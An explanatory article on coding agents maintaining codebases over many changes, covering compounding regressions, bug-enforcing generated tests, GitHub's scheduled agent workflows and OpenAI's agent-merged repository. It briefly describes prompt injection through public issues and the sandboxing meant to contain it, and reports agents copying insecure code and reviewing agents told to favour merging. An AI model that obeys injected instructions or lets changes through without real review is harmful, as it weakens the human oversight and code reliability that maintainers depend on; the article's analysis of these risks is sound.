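# Coding agents in continuous codebase maintenance and the risks of accumulated unreviewed changes

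## How continuous maintenance differs from a single repair

A coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it read a codebase, edit files, run commands and submit changes. Companies and open-source projects now use such agents for maintenance, which means fixing, updating and reorganising existing software. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on long project histories, cites classic estimates that maintenance makes up 60 to 80 percent of software's lifetime cost. When an agent maintains the same codebase week after week, every accepted change becomes part of the code from which the next change starts, so later changes may rely on an error that nobody noticed.

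### The vocabulary, in one small example

A web shop might promise free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more but charge for delivery on an order of exactly 50 euros. The bug is in a single line, which checks whether the total is greater than 50 instead of greater than or equal to 50.

The shop's *repository* contains its files and the record of their earlier versions. A programmer corrects the line and saves the correction as a *commit*, a recorded change with a short message. She then opens a *pull request*, which submits a set of changes for checks and review before they join the main code. A server builds the program and runs the *test suite*, a set of small programs that each check one expected behaviour (for example, that an order of 60 euros ships free, or that an order of 40 does not). Doing this automatically for each change is called *continuous integration*. If the tests pass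 and a colleague approves, she *merges* the pull request, adding the correction to the main code. Passing tests and a colleague's approval are examples of a *merge gate*, a condition that a pull request must meet before it can be merged.

Suppose the correction also broke the discount vouchers. That would be a *regression*, meaning behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it. Or suppose nothing broke, but the programmer typed the number 50 into three separate files because that was quicker than defining it once. Anyone who later wants to raise the threshold to 60 has to find all three places.

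Programmers call this kind of postponed difficulty *technical debt*, a metaphor Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of it. Code debt is the extra difficulty of changing code because of how it is written, even when it passes its tests, as with the three copies of the number 50. An inherited test failure occurs when a test from an earlier task already fails in the code a later task starts from. The remedy for code debt is better-written code, while inherited failures must be kept from carrying over into later tasks.

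### From update bots to coding agents

Automated maintenance is older than language models. A typical program depends on tens to thousands of outside libraries, called dependencies, which regularly release new versions. Bots such as Greenkeeper, Renovate and Dependabot detect these releases and open pull requests that raise the version number. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) describes an early study in which developers who used Greenkeeper updated 1.6 times as often but merged only 32 percent of its pull requests. Updates that broke their code made them suspicious of later ones, and the number of notifications wore them out. Dependabot has a score meant to reduce this suspicion, which shows how often other projects' tests passed after the same update. He and colleagues found that these scores were too scarce to help much, although projects did keep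 their dependencies more up to date with the bot and developers were receptive to its pull requests.

Repair bots also wrote patches. *Repairnator patches programs automatically* (Monperrus, Urli et al., 2019) describes a bot that monitored continuous integration for Java projects, reproduced failures and ran several repair algorithms on them. A typical patch changed a condition or added a check before a statement that crashed. A team member reviewed each patch, then proposed it under the invented identity of a junior engineer named Luc Esape, because developers accept a bot's contributions less readily than identical ones from a person. On 12 January 2018, the bot found its first successful patch 50 minutes after the failing build started, and a developer merged it within the hour. From 6,173 failures, the project proposed twelve patches, and developers merged five. Some of the others were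 never merged because the owner asked for further changes, which the bot could not make.

A language model agent can make broader changes than older bots such as Dependabot. It takes a request in ordinary language, finds the relevant files, edits several at once, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Because its changes are broader, its mistakes can be larger too. A wrong Dependabot update is a wrong version number, which is usually easy to locate, whereas an agent may rewrite a function, its tests and its documentation in one pull request.

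### A fixed starting state and a moving one

In a *one-off repair*, an agent makes a single change to a repository, somebody judges the result once, and no later task builds on it. SWE-bench, the standard test of this kind, gives an agent a real reported issue and starts every task from code that human developers wrote.

*Continuous maintenance* is a recursion:

$$S_i = A_i(S_{i-1})$$

Here $A_i$ is the agent's $i$-th change and $S_i$ is the codebase after the $i$-th task, so $S_3 = A_3(A_2(A_1(S_0)))$. The agent makes its third change to a codebase already shaped by its first two. If the agent produces no valid change, $S_i = S_{i-1}$, and the next task starts from code that still doesn't meet the previous request.

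The request can depend on the history too. Chen and colleagues compare the current code with a target version after each round and derive the next request from the difference, so a fault introduced in round four may become the request in round nine. They also point out that a one-off test cannot distinguish a brittle fix with values typed directly into it from a clean, extensible one, because both can pass exactly the same tests. The difference appears only when the code has to change later, as with the shop's three copies of the number 50.

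Tests, documentation, instruction files and configuration carry forward from one task to the next, along with program code. The next agent may read the documentation as a description of what the program ought to do. Instruction files describe a project's conventions and commands to agents, so one mistaken sentence in them can influence every later task. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined agents' edits to one kind of configuration, the build files that specify how a program is assembled, and counted "code smells", signs of likely trouble in maintenance or security. The edits introduced new smells in 66 files and removed old ones in 31. In 25 instances the smell was a file path or web address written directly into the build file, which can stop working when the path or address changes.

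In Pan and colleagues' experiments, each task began in a fresh session, and only the repository carried over from one task to the next. The reasoning behind an earlier change was therefore lost unless the agent had written it down in the repository.

### What later changes do with an earlier mistake

When an error goes undetected, later work builds on it. Pan and colleagues trace an example in python_unidiff, a library that parses lists of differences between files. They asked an agent to add a function that reads such a list from a string. The project's developers had done this by wrapping the string so that the library could read it like an open file. The agent instead split the string into lines, which dropped the line-ending characters, and its change failed the *hidden tests* (tests that score an agent's work and are never shown to it). The next task was to let another part of the library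 accept strings. The same agent solved this task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it reused its earlier line-splitting logic and failed for the same reason.

A change can pass its tests and still cause failures in later work. In parse_crontab, a scheduling library, the task was to make the code work under Python 3, which no longer has a function called `xrange`. The developers defined the missing name once for the whole file, while the agent replaced it only in the places that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Later commits from the project's history then added code that used the old name, and on a third, unrelated task, 8 of 10 tests failed for the agent's version. The comparison slightly disadvantages the agent, because the people who wrote those later commits were relying on their own fix,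 but people will make similar assumptions in any codebase they share with agents. Pan and colleagues selected this case as an illustration from 1,996 paired tasks, on which agents did worse on average when starting from their own code than from the developers' code.

Agents also copy the patterns they find in existing code, both good and bad. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed code from real C and C++ projects at the site of a known memory-safety flaw and asked agents to rewrite it. They varied only whether similar code elsewhere in the project contained the safety check. When that code lacked the check, the share of results that built and withstood the known exploit was 35.4 percentage points lower on average across five models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91 to 42 percent. Warning the agents not to carry over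 bugs from existing code reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

Those tasks are close to a worst case, since Sun and colleagues picked places where a flaw very similar to a known one existed elsewhere in the project. In their other experiment, the agent had to write a new web application alongside finished ones that the new one did not need. Insecure existing applications lowered the share of correct and secure results by 3.4 points compared with having no existing applications, while secure ones raised it by 4.4. So copying can spread good habits too, and it matters most where the task forces the agent to study existing code. Both experiments measure only one step, from old code to new. It is plausible to infer that the effect builds up over many steps, but neither experiment tested this.

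A test based on faulty code can make a later correction look like a regression. In the shop example, an agent might be asked to add tests before anyone has corrected the delivery rule. It reads the code, finds that delivery is free only above 50 euros, and writes a test that expects an order of exactly 50 euros to be charged the delivery fee. The test passes, but it fails months later when somebody corrects the rule. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, call such a test "fault-enforcing", meaning that it passes on the faulty code and fails on the correct code.

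To measure how common these tests are, Charoosaei and colleagues planted small faults in 145 past pull requests from three large Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas), kept only faults that the projects' own tests missed, and had a language model write tests for the changed code. Between 8 and 17 percent of the generated tests enforced the planted fault, and only 2.4 to 4.8 percent revealed it. Ordinary test generators would have discarded even the tests that revealed it, because they keep only tests that pass on the current code. Several commits later, 83 to 91 percent of the fault-enforcing tests were still harmful. When the faults accumulated in one codebase, the projects' own tests eventually detected 14 to 30 percent of the faults they had initially missed. The faults were artificial, and the figures describe a project where nobody checks the generated tests. *Can we find bugs using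 LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) provides independent support for the underlying tendency. It found that a model became worse at recognising a correct test assertion when the accompanying code was buggy, because it followed what the code did.

An old change becomes harder to undo once others depend on it. According to GitHub's *Reverting a pull request*, undoing a merged pull request creates a new pull request, which can have merge conflicts. *Decentralized Collaborative Knowledge Management using Git* (2018) explains that undoing the latest commit means applying its exact inverse. To undo an earlier commit, the version control system has to merge its inverse with all the later changes, and if they conflict, somebody must decide which parts to keep.

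A revert that applies without conflict can still do damage. Nordic APIs' *What Does Hyrum's Law Mean for API Design?* credits the Google engineer Hyrum Wright with the law, which holds that with enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of a system, whatever its makers promised. For example, an accounting report written in May may rely on 50-euro orders including a delivery fee. Correcting the delivery rule in July would then make the report wrong.

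A change gets harder to revert as time passes. *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018) studied the Linux kernel, where patches are carefully validated, and found that developers later explicitly reverted 2.81 percent of the human-written patches, after a median of 60 days. At one merged change a day, 60 more changes would be on top of the faulty one by then.

### Fifty changes at 98 percent

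A small calculation shows why a good record on single tasks says little about a long series. Suppose each change preserves all earlier behaviour with probability 0.98. Suppose also that the changes are independent and that nobody corrects a break. The probability that fifty changes in a row all preserve earlier behaviour is then

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

If each of fifty changes independently has a 0.98 probability of being safe, an illustrative figure that no study measured, one change will break something on average, and the chance of at least one break is almost two in three. At 0.99 per change, the chance that none of them breaks anything rises to about 0.61. Raising that chance to 0.9 would require a probability of about 0.998 per change.

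The independence assumption fails first, because errors cluster. If ninety of a hundred repositories never break and the other ten break on one in every five changes, the average success rate per change is still 0.98. But after fifty changes, the ninety are intact and the other ten have had about ten breaks each. Real sequences show some of this clustering. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, failures tended to persist and to occur with others. There, 68 percent of the later tasks began from code that already failed an earlier test, and only 1.9 percent of those tasks ended with all tests passing.

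The second assumption, that nobody corrects anything, is too pessimistic for most projects. Pan and colleagues hid the earlier tests from their agents, so the agents could not see what they had broken. If those tests run in continuous integration, an agent or a person can repair a break the day it happens, so how long breaks last matters as much as how often they occur. The codebase may be sound after fifty changes even if change 12 broke something.

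The probability of avoiding a regression can also change from round to round. Chen and colleagues ran twenty models through up to twenty rounds of maintenance per project. Most models completed fewer than a quarter of the projects without any regression, and only two Claude Opus models completed more than half. Under the simple formula, a quarter over twenty rounds would correspond to about 0.93 per round, well below the 0.98 in the illustration. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the twenty models, which is weak evidence of a general trend. Newer models from the same company always had higher overall scores, so these figures have probably changed since the study.

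### What "unreviewed" can hide

An *unreviewed change* is one that joined the main code without a person having examined it. The word covers situations with very different risks.

A merged change may not have been checked at all. Of the 540,665 Dependabot pull requests that He and colleagues collected, only 71.1 percent had a continuous integration result. If a project automatically merges pull requests without one, the bot's changes enter the main code unchecked.

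Much more often, people mean that automated tests were the only check. Tests run quickly and as often as needed, and they catch many regressions, but only in behaviour that somebody thought to test. Researchers on program repair have long used the term "overfitting" for patches that pass every test but are still incorrect. If the agent that made the change also wrote the tests, they may enforce its mistake, as Charoosaei and colleagues describe, and passing them then shows only that the code behaves as written.

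Another agent may instead have read and approved the change, in which case "reviewed by an agent only" is the accurate description. Such a review is useful but limited. When Sun and colleagues gave agents vulnerable code the agents had written and asked them to look for bugs, they identified the flaw in 69.9 percent of cases. When asked to explain the code instead, they attributed the flawed choice to similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5 percent of cases. A separate request for review therefore catches many flaws that the same model has just written, but misses about three in ten. Because the models reviewed only their own code, and all of it was vulnerable, the results don't show how well a different model would review it or how often either would report flaws in sound code.

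## GitHub's scheduled maintenance agents, whose changes people merge

In GitHub's approach to continuous maintenance, agents propose changes on a schedule and people decide which ones to merge. Its research group, GitHub Next, calls this *Continuous AI*, a name modelled on continuous integration. GitHub Next's *Continuous AI* applies the term to any automated use of AI that supports software collaboration, from labelling bug reports to updating documentation. GitHub's *Continuous AI in practice* narrows it to instructions in ordinary language that an agent applies to a repository repeatedly. Continuous integration can check whether a test passes, but not whether a function's comment still describes what the function does.

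In one of GitHub's trials, an agent read the help text of an outside tool every day, found a new option that nobody had documented, and filed an issue before the maintainers noticed. In another, an agent wrote more than 1,400 tests over 45 days for about $80 of model use. It submitted them in small daily pull requests, averaging about 31 tests a day, so that developers could check the work as it arrived. Test coverage, the share of the code that runs during tests, rose from about 5 percent to nearly 100. But coverage doesn't measure whether the tests expect the right results, and the fault-enforcing tests that Charoosaei and colleagues describe would raise it just as much as correct ones.

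### From a Markdown file to a pull request

Teams set up such tasks with GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub released as a technical preview in February 2026. Each workflow is a text file in Markdown, a simple format for headings and lists. Settings at the top fix when the workflow runs, what the agent may read and what it may produce. The task follows in ordinary language. A file for the web shop might look like this:

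```
---
on: daily
permissions:
  contents: read
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    max: 1
    expires: 2
---
Find values that the shop's code repeats in several places.
Define each one once, without changing what customers see,
and propose the result.
```

A command compiles the file into a workflow for GitHub Actions, the company's service for running automated jobs such as tests. The workflow then runs on a schedule or in response to an event, such as a new issue (a bug report or request). The agent can be GitHub's own Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or another. According to GitHub, authors need to recompile the file after changing its settings, but not after editing the task text. Rewording one sentence can therefore change every later run, so GitHub's advice to review changes to these files as code makes sense.

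By default, the agent runs in an isolated container and can read the repository but not change it. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes the aim of keeping secrets such as access tokens out of the agent's reach. To open a pull request or post a comment, the agent writes a request, which GitHub calls a *safe output*, to a file. A separate job with permission to write then checks the request and carries it out. The workflow's author lists the permitted kinds of request, each with a maximum number per run, and the job rejects everything else. Another job can scan the proposed changes for leaked secrets or malicious code before any request is carried out.

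GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) explains that this separation limits the harm from prompt injection, in which an attacker writes instructions meant to mislead the agent. On a public project, anyone can put such instructions in an issue. If the attack succeeds, the attacker controls a process that can only read. The separation protects much less against the agent's own mistakes. The specification lists as a remaining risk that an agent may produce something that looks legitimate but is wrong for the context, and it recommends monitoring and periodic review. The shop's faulty delivery rule could pass all these security checks, so the tests and the reviewer would have to catch it.

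### One clean-up, from trigger to merge

GitHub's jsweep workflow tidies JavaScript files in small steps. In each run, the agent looks for something to simplify and edits its own copy of the code. According to GitHub, if the agent finds nothing worth changing, the run ends without a pull request. Otherwise, the system exports the agent's commits as a patch.

According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the writing job then fetches the latest main code, applies the patch to a new branch (a separate line of development) and opens a pull request. If somebody has changed the same lines in the meantime, the job applies the patch to the older version the agent started from, and a person has to resolve the conflict.

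The job rejects a patch that touches more than 100 files or exceeds 1,024 kilobytes, unless the team raises those limits. It also rejects changes to dependency lists, automation settings, the README and the instruction files that agents read. Blocking changes to the instruction files keeps an agent from passing mistaken instructions on to later tasks. Teams can lift the protection for a workflow meant to maintain any of these files.

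The pull request opens as a draft, with labels that identify the kind of change for reviewers. One recent jsweep change moved duplicated code for shortening and sanitising text into a single shared function. A person who wants the change marks the draft as ready, reviews it and merges it. If nobody acts within two days, the pull request closes automatically, so ignored proposals are rejected rather than added to the codebase without review.

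According to GitHub's *Triggering CI*, GitHub Actions doesn't by default start continuous integration for a pull request that a workflow opened, because automated events could otherwise trigger each other in a cascade. A team that wants automatic test results has to supply an extra access token. Without one, the reviewer may have to judge the change from the code alone.

### Peli's Agent Factory

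GitHub's largest demonstration of the system is Peli's Agent Factory. GitHub's *Welcome to Peli's Agent Factory* describes more than 100 workflows, which the builders ran mostly in gh-aw, the repository where they develop the system. Some workflows sort new issues or investigate failed builds. Others update documentation, improve tests, monitor security, carry out projects that last several days or write poetry for the team. "Meta-agents" monitor the other workflows.

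A 19-part blog series presents the workflows by kind. In the part on documentation, GitHub's *Meet the Workflows*, the builders give these counts of pull requests:

| Workflow | Task | Proposed | Merged | Share merged |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Daily Documentation Updater | Keep documentation accurate and complete | 59 | 57 | 96% |
| Glossary Maintainer | Match the glossary to the code | 10 | 10 | 100% |
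| Documentation Unbloat | Shorten and simplify pages | 103 | 88 | 85% |
| Documentation Noob Tester | Find steps that confuse a new user | 21 | 9 | 43% |
| Slide Deck Maintainer | Update presentation slides | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Multi-device Docs Tester | Check pages on phones, tablets and desktops | 2 | 2 | 100% |

Together, the six workflows proposed 200 changes, and people merged 168 (84 percent). The other 32 suggest that approval wasn't automatic, but the counts don't separate rejected pull requests from any that had expired or were still open.

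These counts come from the agents' builders and cover their own repository, and the share of changes merged doesn't show how closely anyone read them. All ten glossary changes were merged, which could mean that the agent was excellent or that the reviewer had stopped looking. Review times, requested corrections and later reverts would help show which, but the builders don't report them. They also write that generated documentation needs "human/agent review", so an agent may have been the only reviewer of some changes.

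Documentation is also easier to change safely than complex code. Microsoft counted 878 pull requests from the Copilot coding agent to dotnet/runtime, a central part of its .NET platform, between May 2025 and March 2026. Developers merged 535 and closed 253 without merging, a merge rate of 67.9 percent among those decided. The rate for Microsoft's own developers was 87.1 percent. A maintainer had explicitly requested each of the agent's pull requests. Scheduled agents that choose their own tasks might do worse on such a codebase, or better if they kept to easy tasks.

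### Why GitHub leaves the merge to people

In GitHub's account of Continuous AI, Idan Gazit, the head of GitHub Next, gives a practical reason for agents to submit their changes as pull requests: "The PR is the existing noun where developers expect to review work." A pull request shows exactly which lines changed and keeps the discussion in one place, and teams already have rules about who may approve it. Developers can therefore review an agent's change as they would a colleague's, without new tools or habits. In its February announcement, GitHub also promised that "pull requests are never merged automatically" and that people must always review and approve them.

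Having people review and merge the agents' changes works only if the reviewers have enough time. The announcement includes a sample project report dated 9 February 2026, with 16 contributors, 93 pull requests opened and 50 merged. If those are one day's figures and a careful review takes ten minutes, reviewing the merged pull requests alone would take more than eight hours. The report doesn't separate agents' pull requests from people's.

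Agents can also produce changes for much less than it costs people to check them. The 1,400 tests in GitHub's trial cost less than six cents each, which is less than the cost of a developer's time to read one. GitHub's default caps of about $10 per run and $50 per workflow per day limit spending but don't give developers more time to review. The Factory's builders concede that only another workflow can read everything their workflows produce.

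It's hard to tell when approval has become a formality, because quick and careful approvals leave much the same record. Experience with Repo Assist, a workflow that labels issues, answers questions and proposes fixes in neglected projects, provides some indirect evidence. *Repo Assist* (Syme, 2026) describes the maintainer as staying in control through pull request review. Don Syme is a principal researcher at GitHub Next and helped build the Factory.

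In *The Impact of Automated Repository Maintenance Assistance*, Syme reports 578 closed issues and a median tenfold increase in the rate of merging across 13 open-source repositories. Many of these projects had been largely dormant, so the increase started from a low base. Syme found that the most important factor was how quickly the human maintainers made decisions. This suggests that maintainers still controlled what was merged, but maintainers who hold up other work also come under pressure to approve changes faster.

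A team can ask for fewer changes. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated maintenance, recommends matching the number of proposals to the time available for review. It mentions maintainers who found the default pace too high and reduced it but kept the automation. GitHub also describes a setting that lets an organisation stop workflows from opening pull requests at all.

Choosing the right reviewer may help too. According to a third-party summary of a GitHub blog post, Microsoft's Aspire team has an agent draft documentation whenever a code change merges, then asks the engineer who wrote the code to review the draft. The team merged 82 drafts in 30 days, with a median time of 44.8 hours and a merge rate of 100 percent. The engineer is well placed to spot errors, but these figures don't show how thorough the reviews were. Two days could include a careful reading or just a quick look after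 a long wait.

In *Understanding Repositories as Human/Agent Knowledge Factories*, Syme (2026) presents a choice between slowing everyone down with extra review and letting agents clean up afterwards, and he prefers the clean-up. This is plausible for duplicated code, since jsweep can usually merge two copies next week as well as today. Leaving incorrect behaviour for later is riskier, because other changes may rely on it by then. The clean-up also produces more pull requests for somebody to review.

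Organisations outside GitHub and Microsoft have provided little evidence that could test these claims. GitHub quoted three such organisations in its announcement. Home Assistant, an open-source home automation project, uses the workflows to find patterns in thousands of issues. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which supports open-source infrastructure software, uses them for documentation and team reports. The car retailer Carvana uses them for engineering work that includes changes across several repositories. All three quotes are positive, but GitHub selected them for its launch, and none includes a merge rate or a count of later faults.

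### Chains that nobody reviews as a whole

Workflows can act on each other's output, but a reviewer usually looks at one pull request at a time. The Documentation Noob Tester's nine merged changes came from a chain that GitHub traces from 62 discussions to 21 issues to 21 pull requests. GitHub doesn't specify where a person intervened. Someone who reviews only the final pull request can judge whether the new text reads well, but may not check whether the original complaint was right.

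Other teams build chains like this deliberately. SSW's *chain agentic workflows together*, a guide from a software company, describes one agent that files up to 30 issues about outdated documentation and then starts a second agent, which opens pull requests to resolve them. If the first agent uses the wrong criteria for what counts as outdated, that one error can lead to many separate pull requests that each look reasonable.

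In the web shop, a chain of workflows could even turn a bug into the official rule. GitHub suggests using a workflow to find mismatches between documentation and code and correct one or the other. Suppose the help page says delivery is free from 50 euros, but the code still charges for an order of exactly 50. The agent assumes the code is correct and changes the page to "over 50 euros". A reviewer sees that the page now matches the code and merges the change. Another workflow then reads the page and adds a test that checks for a delivery fee at exactly 50. Each approval was reasonable given what the reviewer saw, but nobody checked whether the shop had meant to charge for delivery at exactly 50 euros.

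One of GitHub's security measures could make later agents more likely to accept such an error. The system can filter what an agent reads by how trusted the source is, which is sensible protection against strangers. But GitHub puts merged pull requests in the most trusted category, so a mistaken change enters that category as soon as a hurried reviewer merges it.

GitHub's rule against automated events triggering further workflows limits accidental chains. Teams can still link workflows on purpose, using a safe output that lets one workflow start another. The access token that lets tests run on an agent's pull request also bypasses the rule, so it can start other workflows that respond to the same event.

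### What agents may merge now

The promise from February now has exceptions. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* now lists merging a pull request as an action that teams can permit, although GitHub labels it experimental. Under the GitHub specification of 1 October 2026, the writing job merges only if the required tests have passed, the required approvals are in place and no review discussion remains open. It never merges into the repository's default branch, which normally holds the main code, or into any protected branch.

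The branch that receives the change must also have an open pull request of its own. An agent could therefore merge ten small fixes into a branch for the next release, and a person could decide whether to merge that branch into the main code. Seeing the fixes together might expose a problem that looked harmless in each one. But the reviewer has to read one large change instead of ten small ones, and may assume that somebody has already checked each fix.

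The reviewer of an agent's change may be another agent. Safe outputs include formal reviews, and a team can let an agent approve pull requests, although GitHub recommends restricting agents to comments. If the repository's rules count the agent's approval, a change that only an agent has reviewed can enter the release branch.

GitHub explains that teams can also bypass the safe-output system by giving an agent direct write permission or adding their own jobs, and the limits on safe outputs don't apply to either. The repository's protection rules then determine whether an agent's change can reach the main code without human involvement. Teams can instead require a designated person's approval before any writing job runs, though the specification describes manual approval gates as bottlenecks that defeat the purpose of automation. The system's GitHub front page still advises users to review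 generated changes before merging, but a team that gives an agent direct write access must enforce this itself.

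## OpenAI's agent-written product, where agents merge their own changes

By default, GitHub leaves merging to people, but one product team at OpenAI lets its agents do it. The agents open pull requests, answer review comments and merge the result into the main code without needing a person's approval. Ryan Lopopolo (2026) describes in *Harness engineering* how he and his colleagues came to work this way.

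The team made its first commit to an empty repository in late August 2025, with a rule that nobody would write code by hand. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote the application, tests, documentation, release scripts and the first version of its own instructions for working in the repository. Three engineers, later seven, directed the work. After five months the repository held about a million lines, added through roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. That is about 14 pull requests per working day, with an average net gain of about 670 lines each, so a reviewer would have had to read more than 9,000 new lines a day to keep up.

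The product is a desktop application with a server. Hundreds of people at OpenAI and some outside testers have used it. Lopopolo estimates that writing it by hand would have taken ten times as long. But in an interview, Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, he recalls that for the first month and a half he was ten times slower than he would have been alone. Both figures are the impressions of someone who built the product, and there was no comparison project to check them against.

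Since they couldn't write code, the engineers could only speed up the work by improving the *harness*, meaning the tools, documents, tests, linters and rules an agent works with. (A linter checks code against fixed rules without running it.) When Codex failed at a task, they asked what it lacked and had it build the missing piece.

### One change, from prompt to merge

If an engineer tells Codex that the application freezes when a user opens a large file, Codex starts a private copy of the application, with its own logs and performance measurements, and reproduces the freeze. It records a video of the failure, edits the code, then operates the application again and records a second video showing the fix. A single agent works on some tasks for more than six hours, often while the engineers sleep.

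Codex then reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until they accept it. For the remaining steps, it follows a written procedure that the team calls a skill. Lopopolo told Latent Space that the agent submits the pull request, waits for reviewers and continuous integration, fixes whatever fails, resolves conflicts with newer changes, and keeps working on the pull request until it is merged into the main code. He compares this with large companies, where getting a change merged can take much of a developer's time.

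At first, the authoring agent accepted every comment from the reviewing agents, so some pull requests went through repeated revisions without getting closer to merging. The team then instructed the reviewers to favour merging and leave out minor findings, and allowed the authoring agent to postpone or dispute comments. This is sensible if the reviewers raise too many trivial points, but it also deliberately makes review less strict, and Lopopolo gives no figures for how many faults now get through.

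People can review a pull request before the merge but don't have to, and he says most human review now happens afterwards. Most changes therefore enter the main code after review by an agent only. He compares himself to a technical lead with 500 engineers, who reads a sample of the code to find out where teams are struggling.

Agents merge their own changes, but a person decides when to prepare a release, and a person must approve a short trial of the application before it ships. According to ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* (2026), a summary of a talk by Lopopolo, engineers also review complex plans and the definitions of interfaces between components before agents act on them. The team no longer requires people to read the code, but "zero human review", a phrase used to describe the project, is an overstatement.

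### Fridays, and what replaced them

Codex copies the patterns it finds in the repository, including the bad ones, much as the agents tested by Sun and colleagues omitted safety checks that the existing code lacked. At first the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their working week, manually cleaning up what they called "AI slop". This did not scale, because the amount of code to clean grew with the agents' output, while the hours available on Fridays grew only with the number of engineers.

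The team replaced the manual clean-up with several measures that work together, starting with changes to the agent's instructions. They had tried putting all the instructions in one large AGENTS.md, the file that Codex reads at the start of each session. The file left too little of the agent's limited context for the task, and so many rules were marked as important that the agent couldn't tell which ones mattered. Rules also went out of date without anyone noticing and were hard to check automatically.

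AGENTS.md is now about 100 lines long and works as a table of contents for a docs directory, which holds design decisions, product specifications, plans and known debt, all versioned with the code. For larger jobs, the plan includes a log of progress and decisions so the reasoning isn't lost between sessions, as it could be in Pan and colleagues' experiments. Automated checks look for missing links and outdated pages, and a recurring "doc-gardening" agent proposes corrections to documents that no longer match the code.

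Engineers also add rules when something breaks. Lopopolo describes an alert that went off because a network call had no time limit. In one request, he asked Codex to add the limit and to update the reliability document to require one for every network call. One of his interviewers objected that a rule recorded this way applies everywhere and permanently, including in cases nobody thought of. Lopopolo replied that the prompts allow agents to push back. This helps only when the agent recognises that a case should be an exception.

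Where documentation proves too weak, the team turns the rule into a program. Each part of the application has the same six layers, running from data types through configuration, data access, services and runtime to the user interface, and dependencies between them may run in one direction only. Concerns that cut across the layers, such as login, enter through a single defined interface. Custom linters, which Codex also wrote, reject anything else. In the web shop, such a rule might let the checkout page use the code that works out delivery fees but not the other way round. The error message would tell the agent what to do next:

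```
delivery/service/fees imports delivery/ui/checkout.
A service must not depend on the user interface.
Move the shared value to delivery/types and import it from there.
```

Other linters limit file size and enforce conventions for naming and logging. Lopopolo concedes that companies usually put off an architecture this strict until they have hundreds of engineers. His seven-person team's repository has about 500 packages. He thinks agents need these boundaries early because so many of them work at once and would otherwise interfere with each other.

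A linter can check whether a dependency is allowed, but it can't assess the overall quality of a part of the product. The team therefore keeps a quality document, essentially a table that grades every business area and every layer. Codex reviews the code against the written standards, updates the grades and proposes follow-up work for itself. Cleanup agents use the grades to decide where to look. Lopopolo gives no evidence on how closely the grades track the number of bugs or the effort of later changes. The agent that assigns the grades also belongs to the same family as the agents that wrote the code.

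The "golden principles" are mechanical rules about style and structure. For example, agents should use shared helper functions instead of writing their own. They also must not guess the form of incoming data, so the code must check the data where it enters or use a library that guarantees its form. Background agents regularly scan the repository for code that breaks these principles and open small refactoring pull requests. Most of these take less than a minute to review and then merge automatically.

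Lopopolo compares the process to garbage collection, in which a running program continually frees memory it no longer needs. He also compares technical debt to a high-interest loan that is best repaid in small instalments. This reasoning fits duplicated code well. If the shop's threshold of 50 euros appears in three files today, agents may copy it into ten more next month, so cleaning it up early means changing fewer files.

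Small clean-ups can still do damage. Suppose the shop also requires a minimum order of 50 euros for discount vouchers. A clean-up agent sees the same number in two places and, following the principle about shared code, defines it once for both. All tests pass. When the owner later raises the free-delivery threshold to 60 euros, the voucher minimum rises too. A reviewer who spent a minute on the clean-up would probably approve it, because the changed lines don't show that the two amounts were equal by coincidence.

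According to later accounts, people had a larger part in the cleanup than the February post suggests. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026) describes Friday sessions in which the engineers listed recurring faults, which they then turned into automated checks. When the cleanup jobs proposed changes, a person gave each a thumbs up or down, and the next run took the verdicts into account. ZenML adds that an on-call engineer supervised the unattended agents while the team was learning to trust them. The automation seems to have depended on regular human judgement, at least in that phase.

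### Do instruction files stay accurate?

Much of this depends on agents reading accurate documents. *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (Voria, Cannavale and colleagues, 2026) is a plan, without results, for studying how such files change and whether different kinds of change are associated with better or worse code afterwards. The researchers intend to measure the complexity and coupling of agents' code between one change to the instructions and the next, along with the share of commits that fix earlier mistakes. Even the finished study will show only associations, since a team may rewrite its instructions because the code is getting worse.

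Instruction files elsewhere have been more accurate than OpenAI's experience with its one big file would suggest. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) compared 3,602 instruction files from open-source projects with the code they describe. They estimate that only 2.2 percent of about 41,000 statements about file and folder locations were wrong. Of the initially correct statements they followed, 2.6 percent became outdated over a median of 1.7 months. Developers or their agents fixed 61 percent of the outdated statements, mostly in the same commit that moved the code. The rest were still wrong when the observation ended, after a median of 59 days.

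Rules about dependencies did much worse. Ghimire and Damian found 184 that a program could check, and confirmed that 33 of them (18 percent) were already broken when they were written. Nearly all of these stayed broken. One project told agents not to import a certain library in its business code, but that code imported the library in 107 places. In most cases the code that broke the rule was older than the instruction file, so the rule described an architecture the team wanted but did not have.

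OpenAI's team enforces these rules with linters, and the comparison supports that choice. A linter would have reported the 107 imports on the first day. The team also had the advantage of starting with an empty repository, where no older code could contradict a new rule.

*Agent READMEs* (2025) found that developers had modified 67 percent of Claude Code instruction files more than once. But a study of company repositories, cited in Xu and Wu's *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), found that 73.8 percent of AI configuration files had never changed after their first commit. Frequent editing also doesn't guarantee that a file stays usable. *Agent READMEs* describes files so long and hard to read that people can no longer maintain them, a condition it calls "context debt".

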